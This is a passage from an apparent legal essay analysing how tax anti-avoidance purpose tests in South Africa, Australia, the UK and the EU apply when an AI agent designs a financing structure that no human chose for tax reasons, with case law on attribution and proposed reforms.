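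He looked for such material and found none. The buyer had first offered a straightforward purchase, and no witness could name an advantage that the dividend and the new shares gave it. The sellers had a commercial reason for selling, but Francis distinguished the purpose of the deal from the purpose of giving it this form. He concluded that nobody would have chosen the mechanism without the tax benefit. One shareholder had testified that he "never thought about tax". Francis found this hard to reconcile with the record but did not need to disbelieve him, because a private state of mind could not override the objective evidence of purpose.

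Two arrangements with the same tax effect can still have different purposes, which answers the charge that purpose becomes superfluous. Francis discussed an earlier case, *Conhage*, in which a company that needed capital raised it by selling equipment and leasing it back. The tax advantage was incidental to a real choice between ways of raising money. The storage companies, by contrast, had added steps that changed only the tax. In the loan example, a subsidiary that the agent picks because it already has a bank account and loan documents saves €630,000 a year. A newly formed subsidiary with no function apart from its tax position saves the same amount, but only the first has a commercial explanation.

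The reply is less complete when no human chose the steps. Francis described the purpose enquiry as asking "why this structure was chosen", and he could answer from papers that people wrote while designing it. A circular to shareholders had stated that the reason for the structure was that no capital gains tax would be payable. An agent may produce a plan without any such papers. A court could still ask what each step does apart from saving tax, and infer a tax purpose if it does nothing else. That inference is strong for human planners, because people seldom pay advisers to add pointless steps, but a little weaker for an agent, which may leave a useless step in its plan by mistake. If the agent was minimising cost, though, a step that costs money and remains in its final plan has probably saved money elsewhere.

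The Absa judgment doesn't settle whether an arrangement can have a purpose that no human ever had either, because Macquarie had designed the swap. The case decides only that the taxpayer's own ignorance is no defence. Francis's ruling carries less authority, and Werksmans notes that it may still be appealed.

### Australia's conclusion about a person

Australia's GAAR is Part IVA of its Income Tax Assessment Act 1936. Section 177D requires a conclusion about a person's purpose, but that person's actual thoughts are irrelevant. Part IVA applies if a reasonable observer would conclude that someone who entered into or carried out the scheme, or any part of it, did so for the purpose of enabling a taxpayer to obtain a tax benefit. This person need not be the taxpayer who gets the benefit. If there are several purposes, the tax purpose must be dominant.

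The observer has to draw the conclusion from eight matters:

- the manner in which people entered into or carried out the scheme
- its form and substance
- when it began and how long it lasted
- the tax result it would achieve if Part IVA did not apply
- any change in the taxpayer's financial position
- any change in the financial position of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequence for the taxpayer or those people
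- the nature of the connection between them

The list does not include anyone's state of mind. In *Commissioner of Taxation v Hart* (2004), two judges of the High Court, Australia's highest court, said that the section does not even permit an inquiry into subjective motives. Mr and Mrs Hart had taken out a loan, marketed by their lender as a "wealth optimiser", that covered both their home and a property they let. All their repayments went to the home part, where interest was not deductible, while deductible interest built up on the other part. The court found the necessary purpose in how the loan worked. The Harts had accepted the loan but not designed it, which is roughly what a company does when it adopts an agent's plan. However, the lender's marketing had told them about the tax benefit.

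An AI agent is unlikely to be a "person" under section 177D, so its optimisation target cannot supply the purpose directly. A deployer that signs the contracts is such a person. The court would then infer the purpose of the deployer's conduct from the eight matters, and evidence that the staff never noticed the tax feature would not be a defence. The deployer may be able to rely on the first matter, the "manner" in which it entered into the scheme. This arguably includes how an agent came to select a structure, so a court might admit a record showing that the agent was scored on speed. No court appears to have decided this.

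*Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo* (2025) shows that a taxpayer can also win before purpose becomes decisive. PepsiCo and another American company in its group let Schweppes Australia bottle and sell their drinks under their trade marks. Schweppes bought the concentrate from an Australian company in the group, and the contracts charged no separate royalty. The Australian tax commissioner argued that part of the price was really a royalty, on which withholding tax was due. In the alternative, he claimed diverted profits tax, which was added later to Part IVA. The test for that tax uses the same eight matters and some further ones, but a tax purpose only has to be one of the principal purposes.

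The trial judge thought this purpose test would be satisfied if there was no royalty. In August 2025 the High Court nevertheless rejected the diverted profits tax claim by four votes to three. The majority held that there was no tax benefit, because the commissioner's alternative, a contract in which Schweppes also paid for the trade marks, was not a reasonable prediction of what these unrelated parties would otherwise have agreed. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how to find purpose, but it suggests that the rejected options in an agent's output could become important evidence, since each financing plan the agent compared is a candidate for what the company would otherwise have done.

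### The UK and EU versions

The UK's GAAR, in Part 5 of the Finance Act 2013, applies to "tax arrangements". These are arrangements where, having regard to all the circumstances, it would be "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining a tax advantage was the main purpose or one of the main purposes. This wording is close to that of the PPT and does not specify whose purpose it must be. HMRC must also show that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action in relation to the tax provisions. The circumstances to consider include whether the arrangement is "intended to exploit any shortcomings" in those provisions and whether it involves contrived or abnormal steps. A deployer could argue that nobody intended its agent's plan to exploit anything, but that would address only the first of these factors.

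Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive requires member states to ignore an arrangement when calculating corporate tax if it is not "genuine" and one of its main purposes is to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the tax law. An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it was not put into place "for valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". The word "reasons" suggests a human decision, but the EU's Court of Justice has long inferred the aim of abusive transactions from objective factors. An agent's plan that uses an empty intermediary company would probably fail this test unless the deployer could show a commercial reason for that company. A reason invented afterwards would be hard to accept, because the test depends on why the arrangement was put into place.

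### A deployer who never knew of the tax feature

Suppose a deployer tells its AI agent to fund an acquisition quickly. The agent adds an extra company to the structure, the only lasting result is a lower tax bill, and nobody at the deployer notices. Under the UK rule on company borrowing, the deployer may well keep its deduction, unless a court extends the principle in JTI about going along with somebody else's scheme. All four GAARs are less favourable to the deployer, though other differences between them also affect the result.

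| GAAR | Strength of tax purpose | What else the rule requires | Who must prove the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Sole or main | A tainted element | The taxpayer must disprove it |
| Australia, s 177D | Dominant | A tax benefit compared with a reasonable alternative | The taxpayer must disprove it |
| UK | One of the main purposes | Abuse | HMRC |
| EU directive | One of the main purposes | Conflict with the tax law's purpose, and no genuine commercial reasons | Largely a matter for national law |

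The deployer is most at risk in South Africa. Its ignorance doesn't prevent it from being a party. Once SARS has proved the other elements, the deployer must give a non-tax reason for a company that its own staff cannot explain. It has a similar burden in Australia. In the UK, HMRC would have to prove its case, but it could do so from the structure alone if the extra company has no non-tax use.

Speed is the deployer's best defence. If the agent added the company because the company could open an account within a day, the deployer can point to a commercial function that a direct loan would not have served. The defence is weaker if the tax exemption was what saved the time, as in the earlier filing example. In that case, the answer to Francis's question is that the mechanism would not have been chosen without the tax benefit. The deployer could reply that the agent was seeking the shorter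 process and would have taken it even if it saved no tax. That reply relies on the agent's target, and it is unclear how much weight a court should give that target under an objective test.

A deployer's ignorance may still help it contest penalties. SARS had charged the storage companies a 75% penalty on top of the tax. Francis upheld the tax assessments but treated the penalty as a separate question about the companies' conduct. He decided that question in their favour because they had taken professional advice and disclosed the transaction before any audit. A deployer that filed whatever its agent produced could not rely on either point, and would have to show that trusting the agent was itself reasonable care.

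## Attributing an AI system's design to a person

Under the UK rule on company borrowing, an arrangement's structure is only evidence of what people intended. The same is true of the PPT if Lang reads its purpose limb correctly. If an AI agent designed the arrangement and no human noticed the tax saving, the taxpayer can argue that nobody intended to save tax. To overcome that argument, the tax authority would need some form of attribution, which means treating the act, knowledge or purpose of one person or system as that of another.

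An agent's acts are fairly easy to attribute. If a parent company's agent concludes a loan in the parent's name, hardly anyone would deny that the parent has made a loan. Attributing a purpose is harder because the agent may not have one.

### The AI agent as an adviser

Companies have long bought tax plans from people who understood them better than the directors did. In 2001 the High Court of Australia considered such a plan in *Federal Commissioner of Taxation v Consolidated Press Holdings*. The group wanted to join a takeover bid for BAT in the United Kingdom, and one of its companies, ACP, borrowed money for the bid. If ACP had bought shares directly in the group's British company, the dividends would have been foreign income, and section 79D of the Australian tax act would have stopped ACP from deducting the interest from its other income in the first year and probably the second. So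 ACP bought shares in another group company, MLG, which bought the shares in the British company. The takeover never went ahead, but ACP still claimed the deduction.

Advisers at the accounting firm Arthur Young had thought of putting MLG in the middle. The trial judge found, "with some doubt", that the dominant purpose of some advisers was to secure the deduction. ACP objected that section 177D concerns the people who entered into or carried out the scheme, and the advisers had done neither. The High Court agreed that a finding about an adviser's purpose is pointless unless the court attributes it to someone the section covers. But it held that attributing the purpose to the companies was "both possible and appropriate". Evidence that no director or employee had ever heard of section 79D would not have decided the case for ACP.

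To use this reasoning against a client, a tax authority must show that the adviser had a tax purpose and that the client took part in the scheme the adviser designed. If the adviser is an AI agent, the authority probably can't show the first, because the agent has no purpose in law.

The court's second line of reasoning does not depend on the adviser having a mind. The court inferred that Parliament had based section 177D on objective matters partly so that it would not depend on the taxpayer's "fiscal awareness". An observer can draw a conclusion about ACP from what MLG did in the structure, regardless of who thought of using MLG. An Australian deployer would therefore gain little by pointing out that its adviser was a machine. This reasoning is not available under section 442 in England, because the Court of Appeal in JTI tied the company's purpose to its own decision makers.

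The High Court also justified attributing the advisers' purpose on the practical ground that people who take part in complex international transactions can be expected to worry about tax and seek expert advice. That reasoning fits a company that licenses an AI tool for tax planning, but attribution is unnecessary there because choosing the tool already shows a tax aim. A tax authority would most need the analogy with an adviser where the company asked a general-purpose agent for a quick loan, but the court's reasoning fits that case poorly.

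A tax authority could instead look for a human adviser behind the software. If a developer builds a library of treaty routes into its product, its employees presumably want customers to save tax. They have never heard of this loan, but the trial judge in *Consolidated Press* did not identify a particular adviser who had the purpose. He thought that one named adviser might not have had it, "but there were others". An Australian court might accept an equally general finding about a developer's tax team. It would be a much larger step to find a tax purpose at a company that trained a general language model and gave no thought to tax.

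### The AI agent as a tool

If software is only a tool, its output might reflect the mind of whoever programmed it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide what a trading company knew when its software made trades by itself.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform, where B2C2 traded using software that a Mr Boonen had programmed. When the platform ran short of orders, the software offered to sell ether at a "deep price" of 10 bitcoins each, far above the market rate. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems reduced the number of orders. The platform then closed the positions of two customers who had traded on borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. Quoine argued that it could cancel the trades because, among other reasons, B2C2 knew or should have known that the customers were trading by mistake.

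Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, generally does only what it was programmed to do. It therefore examined Boonen's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades. Quoine did not need to show that he foresaw the exact mistake, but it did need to show that he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the deep price, and that he was acting to take advantage of this. Quoine lost because the trial judge had found that Boonen set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

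A tax authority borrowing this approach would have to trace the arrangement back to a programmer's choices and show that the programmer made them to save tax. The planner that rediscovered the Double Irish suits this approach well, since humans wrote its formula and its legal rules. Its programmers could not have known in advance which structure would score best, but the court's point about foresight applies here too. Someone who sets a planner to minimise tax, expecting it to find a suitable structure, has a tax aim even if they never considered the particular structure it finds.

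This approach is much harder to apply to a system that learns. A developer trains a language model on vast amounts of text, and nobody writes the step that leads from "fund the borrower quickly" to a subsidiary in a treaty state. The difficulty would remain even if an engineer set the model to give the same answer every time, because no programmer would have chosen that answer. Boonen also wrote his program for B2C2's own trading, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers and no connection with the taxpayer's business.

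The trial judge expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly where a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own". *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* argues instead that an AI system's actions remain constrained by its programming and that existing doctrines can sensibly apply to them. Training and instructions do constrain an agent, but a developer who lets an agent choose among hundreds of financing plans has not thereby chosen the one that saves tax.

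Another part of the majority's reasoning may be more useful for tax. The court would consider what "the person running the algorithm" learned later, if that person then let the algorithm continue in order to exploit the mistake. Suppose treasury staff notice after three loans that their agent keeps using a subsidiary in a treaty state, and they leave it running because of the tax savings. From then on, the staff have a tax aim of their own. The tax authority must still prove that aim, because under BlackRock knowing about the saving is not enough.

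Judge Mance, who dissented, thought it wrong to ignore the circumstances of the trades just because the parties had left the trading to computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning of the trades. When B2C2 learned of them, it realised at once that something had gone wrong, and it emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

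A tribunal could similarly imagine showing an agent's plan to an honest treasurer and asking what the extra company was for. This would work for a learning system, because it doesn't matter how the system reached its output. But it would establish only what the treasurer would have understood, whereas section 442 depends on what the company's decision makers wanted.

### Attribution by rule

A legislature can attribute an automated act to someone without examining anyone's state of mind. In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. The Model Law binds nobody until a state enacts it.

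Under Article 7 of the model law, the parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law (2025) lists factors for identifying the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. The user does not have to know about the individual operations.

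The model law contains no rule on states of mind. Its drafters considered one but left it out because legal requirements vary so much, and they expected judges to identify the relevant factors in each case. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be evident from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. The guide also describes automated systems as tools with no independent will, so a court could hardly use Article 7 to transfer a purpose from the agent to the deployer.

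The model law could still help a tax authority prove that an agent's act was the deployer's. If an agent moved a loan into a subsidiary unsupervised, a deployer in a state that had enacted Article 7 would find it hard to deny that the transfer was its own. That would not satisfy the dissenting judge in Absa, who thought that a party must also know of the arrangement. Article 7 also covers only forming and performing contracts, which leaves out other steps in a tax plan, such as filing a return.

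Article 10 is worded more broadly. Unless another law provides otherwise, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot escape the consequences merely because an automated system did the work. A tax authority might cite this against a deployer that blames its agent. But borrowing for a tax purpose does not break the law. The company only loses a deduction, and a tribunal would still have to find that it had such a purpose.

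### Objective standards in place of intention

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would stop looking for a machine's intention altogether. They worry that people could escape liability by using AI wherever the law requires intent. They draw on two techniques that courts already use for humans. Courts ascribe an intention, as when tort law treats someone who knows that harm is practically certain as having intended it, or they compare conduct with an external standard such as reasonable care. Under the proposal, courts would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The people who design and use the program would have to act reasonably, even where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose.

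Ayres and Balkin think subjective tests are justified mainly because they protect human liberty. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to sue for defamation, because people who feared liability for honest mistakes would speak less freely. A program has no such liberty to protect, so they conclude that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

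The standards proposed for AI agents in defamation and copyright work poorly in tax. One standard presumes that an agent intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, but almost every tax saving is a foreseeable consequence of the plan that produces it. If a court attributed that presumed intention to the deployer, an ordinary interest deduction could be enough to show a tax purpose. Lady Justice Falk rejected much the same result for human directors in BlackRock. The standard of reasonable care is also hard to apply, because claiming a relief that the law offers is not in itself careless.

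The argument from liberty is weaker in tax, too, because the company has liberty at stake even though its agent has none. If the agent picks the less heavily taxed of two commercial routes, it isn't obvious why the company should lose the protection that Lord Upjohn gave human decision makers in *Brebner*. Ayres and Balkin's principle about substitution does have force against a group that uses an agent so that no human will know about the tax. But it supports treating the deployer only as strictly as if a human had done the work.

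Other scholars are more willing to say that a machine's conduct can be intentional for a particular legal purpose. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which autonomous agents persist in a goal and form strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when a given legal doctrine should treat AI conduct as intentional, without making the AI system a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, this proposal would let the law attribute that conduct to developers, deployers, integrators or users.

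If a court accepted this, it could apply the reasoning in *Consolidated Press*. An agent that kept rejecting taxed routes and searching for untaxed ones might count as having a tax purpose, which the court could then attribute to its deployer. An English court applying section 442 would find this difficult, because *Brebner* ties even a company's intention to the humans who run it. The court would also have to decide which of the four possible recipients mattered, because the purpose of a developer or integrator is not the borrower's purpose.

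The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, raises these problems in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The paper treats the mental element, who might be liable and the opacity of AI systems as separate issues. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes the Commission's concern that there may be cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does. The paper makes no proposals for reform, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, but it mentions legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option that could fill gaps in liability.

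Legal personality would not by itself solve the problem of attributing purpose to an AI system, since a company is already a legal person and judges still have to look for its purpose in human minds. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to corporations and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any such person, and she concludes that personality is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how private law applies to new technology, starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality in English law, and adds that people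 and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to AI.

### Proposals made for tax

Parsons, Marais and Hattingh (2024), in *Regulating Tax Avoidance Driven by AI Neural Networks*, assess how well GAARs in South Africa and elsewhere can deal with avoidance driven by AI. They want regulators to act proactively, and they stress international coordination and an "all of government" approach.

The existing rules for dividing a multinational's income among countries give considerable weight to where people take certain decisions. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026), in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules*, point out that these rules do not expressly require a natural person to decide. The rules do assume that someone can identify the decision makers and locate them in a particular country. Purpose tests that look to a company's board share part of this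 assumption, because a tribunal has to identify the decision makers before it can ask what they wanted. Location matters much less to a purpose test, so a solution for income allocation would not necessarily work for anti-avoidance rules.

### Treating the deployer as having the purpose

Legislators could deem the deployer to have whatever purpose its system's output appears to serve. Suppose Parliament added this rule to section 442, and an AI agent designed JTI's nine-step plan without anyone noticing the tax effect. A tribunal would ask what a reasonable observer would think the Cayman company was for. If the company's only use was to prevent the interest from being taxed, the tribunal would treat the deployer as having a tax purpose, even though no human had one.

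Attribution is easier in tax than in the law on accidents or defamation because some taxpayer always claims the benefit, even though it may be unclear which human is responsible for what an agent did. The drafter would still have to name the right company. In JTI, the parent arranged the plan and a new UK subsidiary borrowed the money. If the parent deployed the agent, a rule that deemed only the deployer to have a tax purpose would not affect the subsidiary's purpose, which is the one that matters under section 442. The rule would therefore have to cover any company that takes part in an arrangement the agent designed.

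The drafter must also say when an output "displays" a tax purpose. A workable condition is that the plan contains a step with no substantial function apart from saving tax. A lower tax bill alone cannot be enough, because the rule would then apply to every deduction. In the loan example, a subsidiary formed only for its treaty position would meet the condition, but one that the agent picked for its existing bank account would not.

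The hardest problem for the new rule is treating human advisers and AI agents equally. Under the present law, a company should normally keep its deduction if a human adviser hides the tax motive and gives the board convincing commercial reasons. Under the new rule, a company would lose the deduction if its agent merely failed to mention tax. UNCITRAL's model law rests on the principle that the law should not treat a transaction differently solely because it is automated. A company may be able to test and question its own agent more easily than it can discover what an adviser is thinking, but this only partly justifies the difference, since companies can question advisers too.

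A rebuttable presumption would be fairer than an absolute rule. South Africa's GAAR already contains a presumption of tax purpose that the taxpayer can rebut. A narrower presumption for AI-designed arrangements would apply only to steps with no apparent commercial function, and the deployer could rebut it by showing what the step was for. Parliament could avoid the inequality completely by applying the same presumption to plans by human advisers. That would change section 442 for everyone, which may be more honest if the real objection is to companies that don't ask what they are signing.

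### Replacing purpose with effect

A legislator could also disregard the taxpayer's purpose and consider only what the arrangement does. It would then make no difference whether a tax partner or an AI agent had designed the structure, so nobody would have to attribute the design to a person.

The new rule would have to refuse only benefits that conflict with the object and purpose of the provision granting them, because otherwise it would abolish the reliefs. Lang already reads the PPT in roughly this way, and the Burlington case suggests that courts can decide disputes on that basis.

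Treaty relief suits this approach better than interest deductions do. The treaty partners can say that they wanted to help their own residents invest, and a company that merely passes interest to a parent elsewhere falls outside that aim. Parliament lets companies deduct interest for a much broader reason, which is that interest is a cost of doing business. In BlackRock, LLC5 really did borrow $4 billion and owe interest on it. A court could not easily say that the deduction defeated Parliament's reason unless it considered why LLC5 had been put into the structure.

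The change would also affect people who never considered tax. In the speed version of the loan, the purpose limb of the PPT probably lets the group keep the exemption. A rule based on effect and the treaty's object would probably take it away, leaving the group worse off than if the parent had lent directly. This result is defensible because the treaty partners never meant such a parent to have the exemption. But a purpose test exists partly to protect taxpayers who had a good commercial reason for what they did, and dropping it would remove that protection from human planners as well. That is a lot to give up to close a gap that appears only when nobody wanted the tax saving.

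### Duties and penalties for designers and suppliers

Instead of changing whose purpose counts, a legislature could act against the people who provide avoidance schemes. The UK's penalties for enablers of tax avoidance, in force since November 2017, are an existing model. Under Schedule 16 to the *Finance (No. 2) Act 2017*, when a taxpayer has entered into abusive tax arrangements and they are defeated, each person who "enabled" them must pay a penalty. HMRC's factsheet *Compliance checks penalties for enablers of defeated tax avoidance* lists five kinds of enabler:

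- a designer of the arrangements
- a manager of the arrangements
- someone who marketed the arrangements to the taxpayer
- an enabling participant in the arrangements
- a financial enabler of the arrangements

An enabler must be acting in the course of a business and need fit only one of the five descriptions, according to HMRC's *Identify who is classed as an enabler of tax avoidance*. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *Penalties for enablers* explains that the rules build on 2014 rules against promoters of avoidance schemes and extend much further, to people involved at any step in developing, designing, managing or implementing a scheme.

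These rules could already cover some suppliers of AI tools. A business that configures an agent for a client, gives it a library of tax structures and sells the resulting plan looks like a designer, and probably a marketer too. The developer of a general-purpose model is much less likely to be covered. It designed the system, but the schedule refers to a designer "of the arrangements", and the developer probably doesn't know about them. The AI agent is not a "person" and could not pay a penalty. If a company's own staff run the agent, there may be no outside enabler.

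The size of the penalty is another weakness. Ross Martin's *What penalties apply to Enablers of Tax Avoidance* explains that the penalty equals what the enabler received for enabling the arrangements, with no deduction for costs. That can be a large sum for an adviser who charges a large fee for one scheme. But suppose a developer charges £30,000 a year for an agent that does all of a company's treasury work, and one of the agent's plans saves £9 million in tax. Even if the developer counts as an enabler, its penalty could not be much more than the subscription, and might be only the small part of it that relates to that plan. An effective penalty for software suppliers would need a different measure, such as a share of the tax at stake.

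Enabler penalties do not solve the attribution problem either, because HMRC can charge them only after the taxpayer's arrangement has been defeated. If the company keeps its deduction because nobody had a tax purpose, and no other rule defeats the arrangement, HMRC cannot charge any enabler a penalty.

A duty that applies while an agent is being built or used would not depend on the tax arrangement later being defeated. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing AI agents to obey human laws. This would help against an agent that falsifies a tax return. It would do less against avoidance, because the steps are usually lawful and a purpose test only removes the benefit. An agent told to obey the law could still form the Cayman company without breaching that instruction. To do more against avoidance, its designers would have to make it predict how a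 tribunal would apply the purpose test and avoid plans that would probably fail.

A duty to disclose would be simpler. A legislature could require suppliers of financial agents to make them identify any step that appears to do nothing but save tax, and estimate the saving. The loan agent would then have to report that the new subsidiary costs €120,000 a year, saves €750,000 of withholding tax and does nothing else. Directors who read this and approved the plan would know what the subsidiary was for, so a tribunal could consider their purpose under the existing cases and would not need to determine the agent's.

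The duty would have limits, because an agent may misjudge what a step is for, and a company can build its own agent from a freely available model that has no supplier to regulate. Directors might also stop reading the reports, so the legislature could require the company to record why it accepted each step the agent had marked. Someone in the company would then have to give a reason before the loan is made. Of the three kinds of reform, the duty interferes least with the tests, and it can be combined with a rebuttable presumption against companies that ignore it.

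## Optimisation with no stated tax aim: does it escape the tests or trigger them?

A company that never mentioned tax to its AI agent can argue that no purpose test applies to the agent's design, but this works only if its people really had no tax aim and the test depends on what they were thinking. A tax authority can argue instead that an agent which counts tax as a cost gives everything it designs a tax purpose. Accepting that argument would deny companies reliefs that legislators meant them to have.

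### The escape argument

Suppose the treasury agent has routed the loan through the subsidiary in the treaty state, on instructions that asked only for cheap funding. The group could argue as follows:

1. A purpose test applies only if obtaining the tax benefit was a main purpose of what happened.
2. A purpose can exist only in a mind.
3. In law the agent has no mind, so it had no purpose.
4. The staff who deployed the agent wanted cheap funding and nothing else.
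5. Nobody therefore aimed at the tax saving, which was only an effect of the loan.
6. An effect is not a purpose, so the test does not apply.

Under a subjective test, the fourth step is the weak one. Tax is a cost to the group, so a treasurer who wants the lowest total cost wants a low tax bill just as he wants a low bank fee. Calling his aim "cheap funding" doesn't settle the matter. In BlackRock, the Court of Appeal relied on Lord Justice Millett's judgment in an earlier case about Vodafone. He said that a tribunal must first find the particular object the directors were trying to achieve, and that the tribunal, not the taxpayer, then decides how to classify it. If the treasurer's object was the lowest cost after tax, a tribunal could classify part of that object as a tax advantage even though he never thought of it that way.

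However, if step 4 is true, the rest of the argument is sound under a subjective test. A group that cared only about speed and whose staff never noticed the exemption has a good case under the UK rule on company borrowing.

Under an objective test, the argument fails at step 2, because a reasonable observer can infer a purpose from the structure without finding anyone who had it in mind. Australia's rule works this way, as International Tax Review's *Australian Federal Court delivers important judgment on anti-avoidance provisions* confirms, and the majority in Absa took a similar approach. The outcome under the PPT is less certain, because step 2 holds if Lang is right that the PPT's purpose limb concerns human intention.

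The group can still pass an objective test, but it must show that the structure has a convincing explanation other than tax. Proof that nobody was thinking about tax does not provide that explanation.

### The trigger argument

The tax authority's argument is shorter:

1. The agent's score includes tax.
2. Tax therefore affects the score of every plan that the agent compares.
3. The agent picks the plan with the best score, so it always picks partly for tax.
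4. A plan picked partly for tax has a tax purpose.

This argument doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds, because a person chose the score. But step 3 is often false. Suppose three banks offer a company the same loan at 5%, 5.5% and 6%, and the company can deduct all the interest. The 5% loan is cheapest both before and after tax, so tax makes no difference to the agent's choice, even though the agent counted it for each loan.

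Step 4 is wrong even when tax decides the choice. An agent that picks whichever of two ordinary loans costs less after tax is doing what Lord Upjohn, in *Brebner*, expected of any sensible businessman.

His remark has limits, though. He rejected an automatic inference and left the question to the tribunal that hears the evidence, and in *JTI* the Court of Appeal took it mainly to mean that the specific facts matter. He also had in mind a transaction that a business could genuinely carry out in either way. An agent that can form companies and move loans between them may find another way that would not exist without the tax saving, and *Brebner* gives a deployer much less help with such a plan.

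Lady Justice Falk's point about reliefs is a stronger answer to the trigger argument. Suppose a company needs £10 million for a factory, and its agent compares a loan at 6% with new shares on which investors expect a 5% dividend. Interest on the loan would be £600,000 a year, but deducting it at a 25% tax rate would save £150,000, so the net cost would be £450,000. The dividends would cost £500,000 a year and are not deductible. The agent recommends the loan, but without tax it would have recommended the shares.

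In BlackRock, Falk required something more than a valuable relief to show a tax purpose, because Parliament gave companies the deduction and it might well be wrong, she said, for directors to ignore it when deciding what is best for their company. Under the trigger argument, the company would have a tax purpose simply because the deduction made the loan cheaper.

*Burlington* concerned a treaty exemption rather than a deduction, and Falk applied the same reasoning in the Court of Appeal. If HMRC were right, she wrote, it would be hard to see how anyone could rely on the exemption when it had more than incidental economic significance. She distinguished *Fisher*, in which a family moved its betting business to Gibraltar. Nothing in the legislation there was meant to confer the advantage the family wanted, and the rule in question was expressly designed to prevent avoidance through transfers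 of assets abroad.

A tribunal therefore has to consider both how much the benefit mattered and whether the legislator meant someone in the taxpayer's position to have it. An agent's score usually doesn't separate benefits the legislator intended from those it did not. A euro saved through an ordinary interest deduction improves the score as much as a euro saved through an empty subsidiary. A tribunal that knows only that the score included tax cannot tell which kind of saving the agent found.

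Falk made these remarks in addition to the main reasoning in Burlington, which rested on the words "take advantage of". She also accepted that whether a purpose is a main one remains a question of fact. As an earlier judge had put it, a tax advantage can be a "feature" or a "relevant factor" in a decision without being a main object of it.

Lawyers nevertheless expect the remarks to matter beyond treaties. In *Treaty WHT exemption not main purpose of loan acquisition* (2026), Simmons & Simmons reads them as suggesting that courts should apply the narrower approach more widely. The firm acted for Burlington, so it is not neutral. The law firm Weil more cautiously says the principles "potentially" apply more widely, for example to the rule on company borrowing and to a purpose test for exchanges of shares.

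### Purposes that nobody had in mind

Staff may truthfully say that they never thought about tax and still have had a tax purpose. The authority for this is the House of Lords' decision in *Mallalieu v Drummond* (1983). Miss Mallalieu, a barrister, spent about £500 in one tax year on replacing and cleaning her court clothes. The commissioners who first heard her appeal accepted that she would have spent none of it but for the bar's dress rules. They also accepted that she had enough private clothes to keep her warm and decent, and that she did not think about warmth or decency when she bought the court clothes.

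The commissioners still found she had a second purpose. The High Court and the Court of Appeal disagreed because her conscious reasons were all professional, but the House of Lords restored the commissioners' decision by four votes to one. Lord Brightman said she needed clothes to travel to work and to wear when she got there, so providing them was "one object, though not a conscious motive". Lord Elwyn-Jones, dissenting, thought the commissioners had accepted her evidence about her purpose and then disregarded it. He considered warmth and decency incidental benefits of clothes that her profession forced her to wear.

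Lord Brightman accepted that an unavoidable result is not always a purpose. He gave the example of a medical consultant who flies to the South of France for a week to treat a friend and stays at the friend's house. The week on the Riviera is one of his purposes if it is any part of his reason for going, but merely an effect of the journey if he goes only to treat his patient, however much he enjoys the stay.

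In BlackRock, the Court of Appeal examined two later cases that fall on either side of this line. In the first, an accounting firm asked some of its partners to move to other offices and paid their removal costs, including refitting carpets and curtains. The firm's motive was to help its business, but the House of Lords held that the spending "cannot but have been intended" to give the partners comfortable homes as well. In the second, the Vodafone case, a company paid to end an agreement that obliged it to pay fees for know-how it no longer needed. This helped other companies in the group, but the directors' object was to get rid of their own company's liability, and the wider benefit was only a consequence.

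Lady Justice Falk explained in BlackRock that Miss Mallalieu lost because, if asked, she would have had to accept that her clothes would keep her warm and that she intended them to. In Burlington, Lord Justice Snowden added that a tribunal errs in law if it fails to recognise such a purpose when a result is inextricably linked with what someone did.

Suppose an analyst sets the agent's target by copying "minimise the after-tax cost of funding" from last year's template, without thinking about tax. If asked whether she meant the agent to count tax, she would have to say yes, because the target includes it. A tribunal could still reasonably find that she intended to keep tax low.

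It would be harder to find that the analyst intended to obtain this particular treaty exemption. Miss Mallalieu knew that clothes keep people warm, and any suit she bought would have done so. The analyst did not know that the agent would use a subsidiary in a treaty state, and a plan without a treaty might have met her target just as well. Her position is closer to that of the liquidators who sold the debt claim in Burlington. According to Snowden, the treaty article was not in their minds "consciously or subconsciously", and from their perspective it was not inevitable that the buyer would rely on it.

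How much this helps the group depends on the rule. The old Irish clause required a purpose of taking advantage of a particular treaty article, and the analyst had no such purpose. Section 442 covers any tax advantage, so a general wish to reduce tax could be enough if it was a main purpose of the borrowing. But it would have to be the borrower's purpose, and an analyst at the parent company does not normally decide for the borrower.

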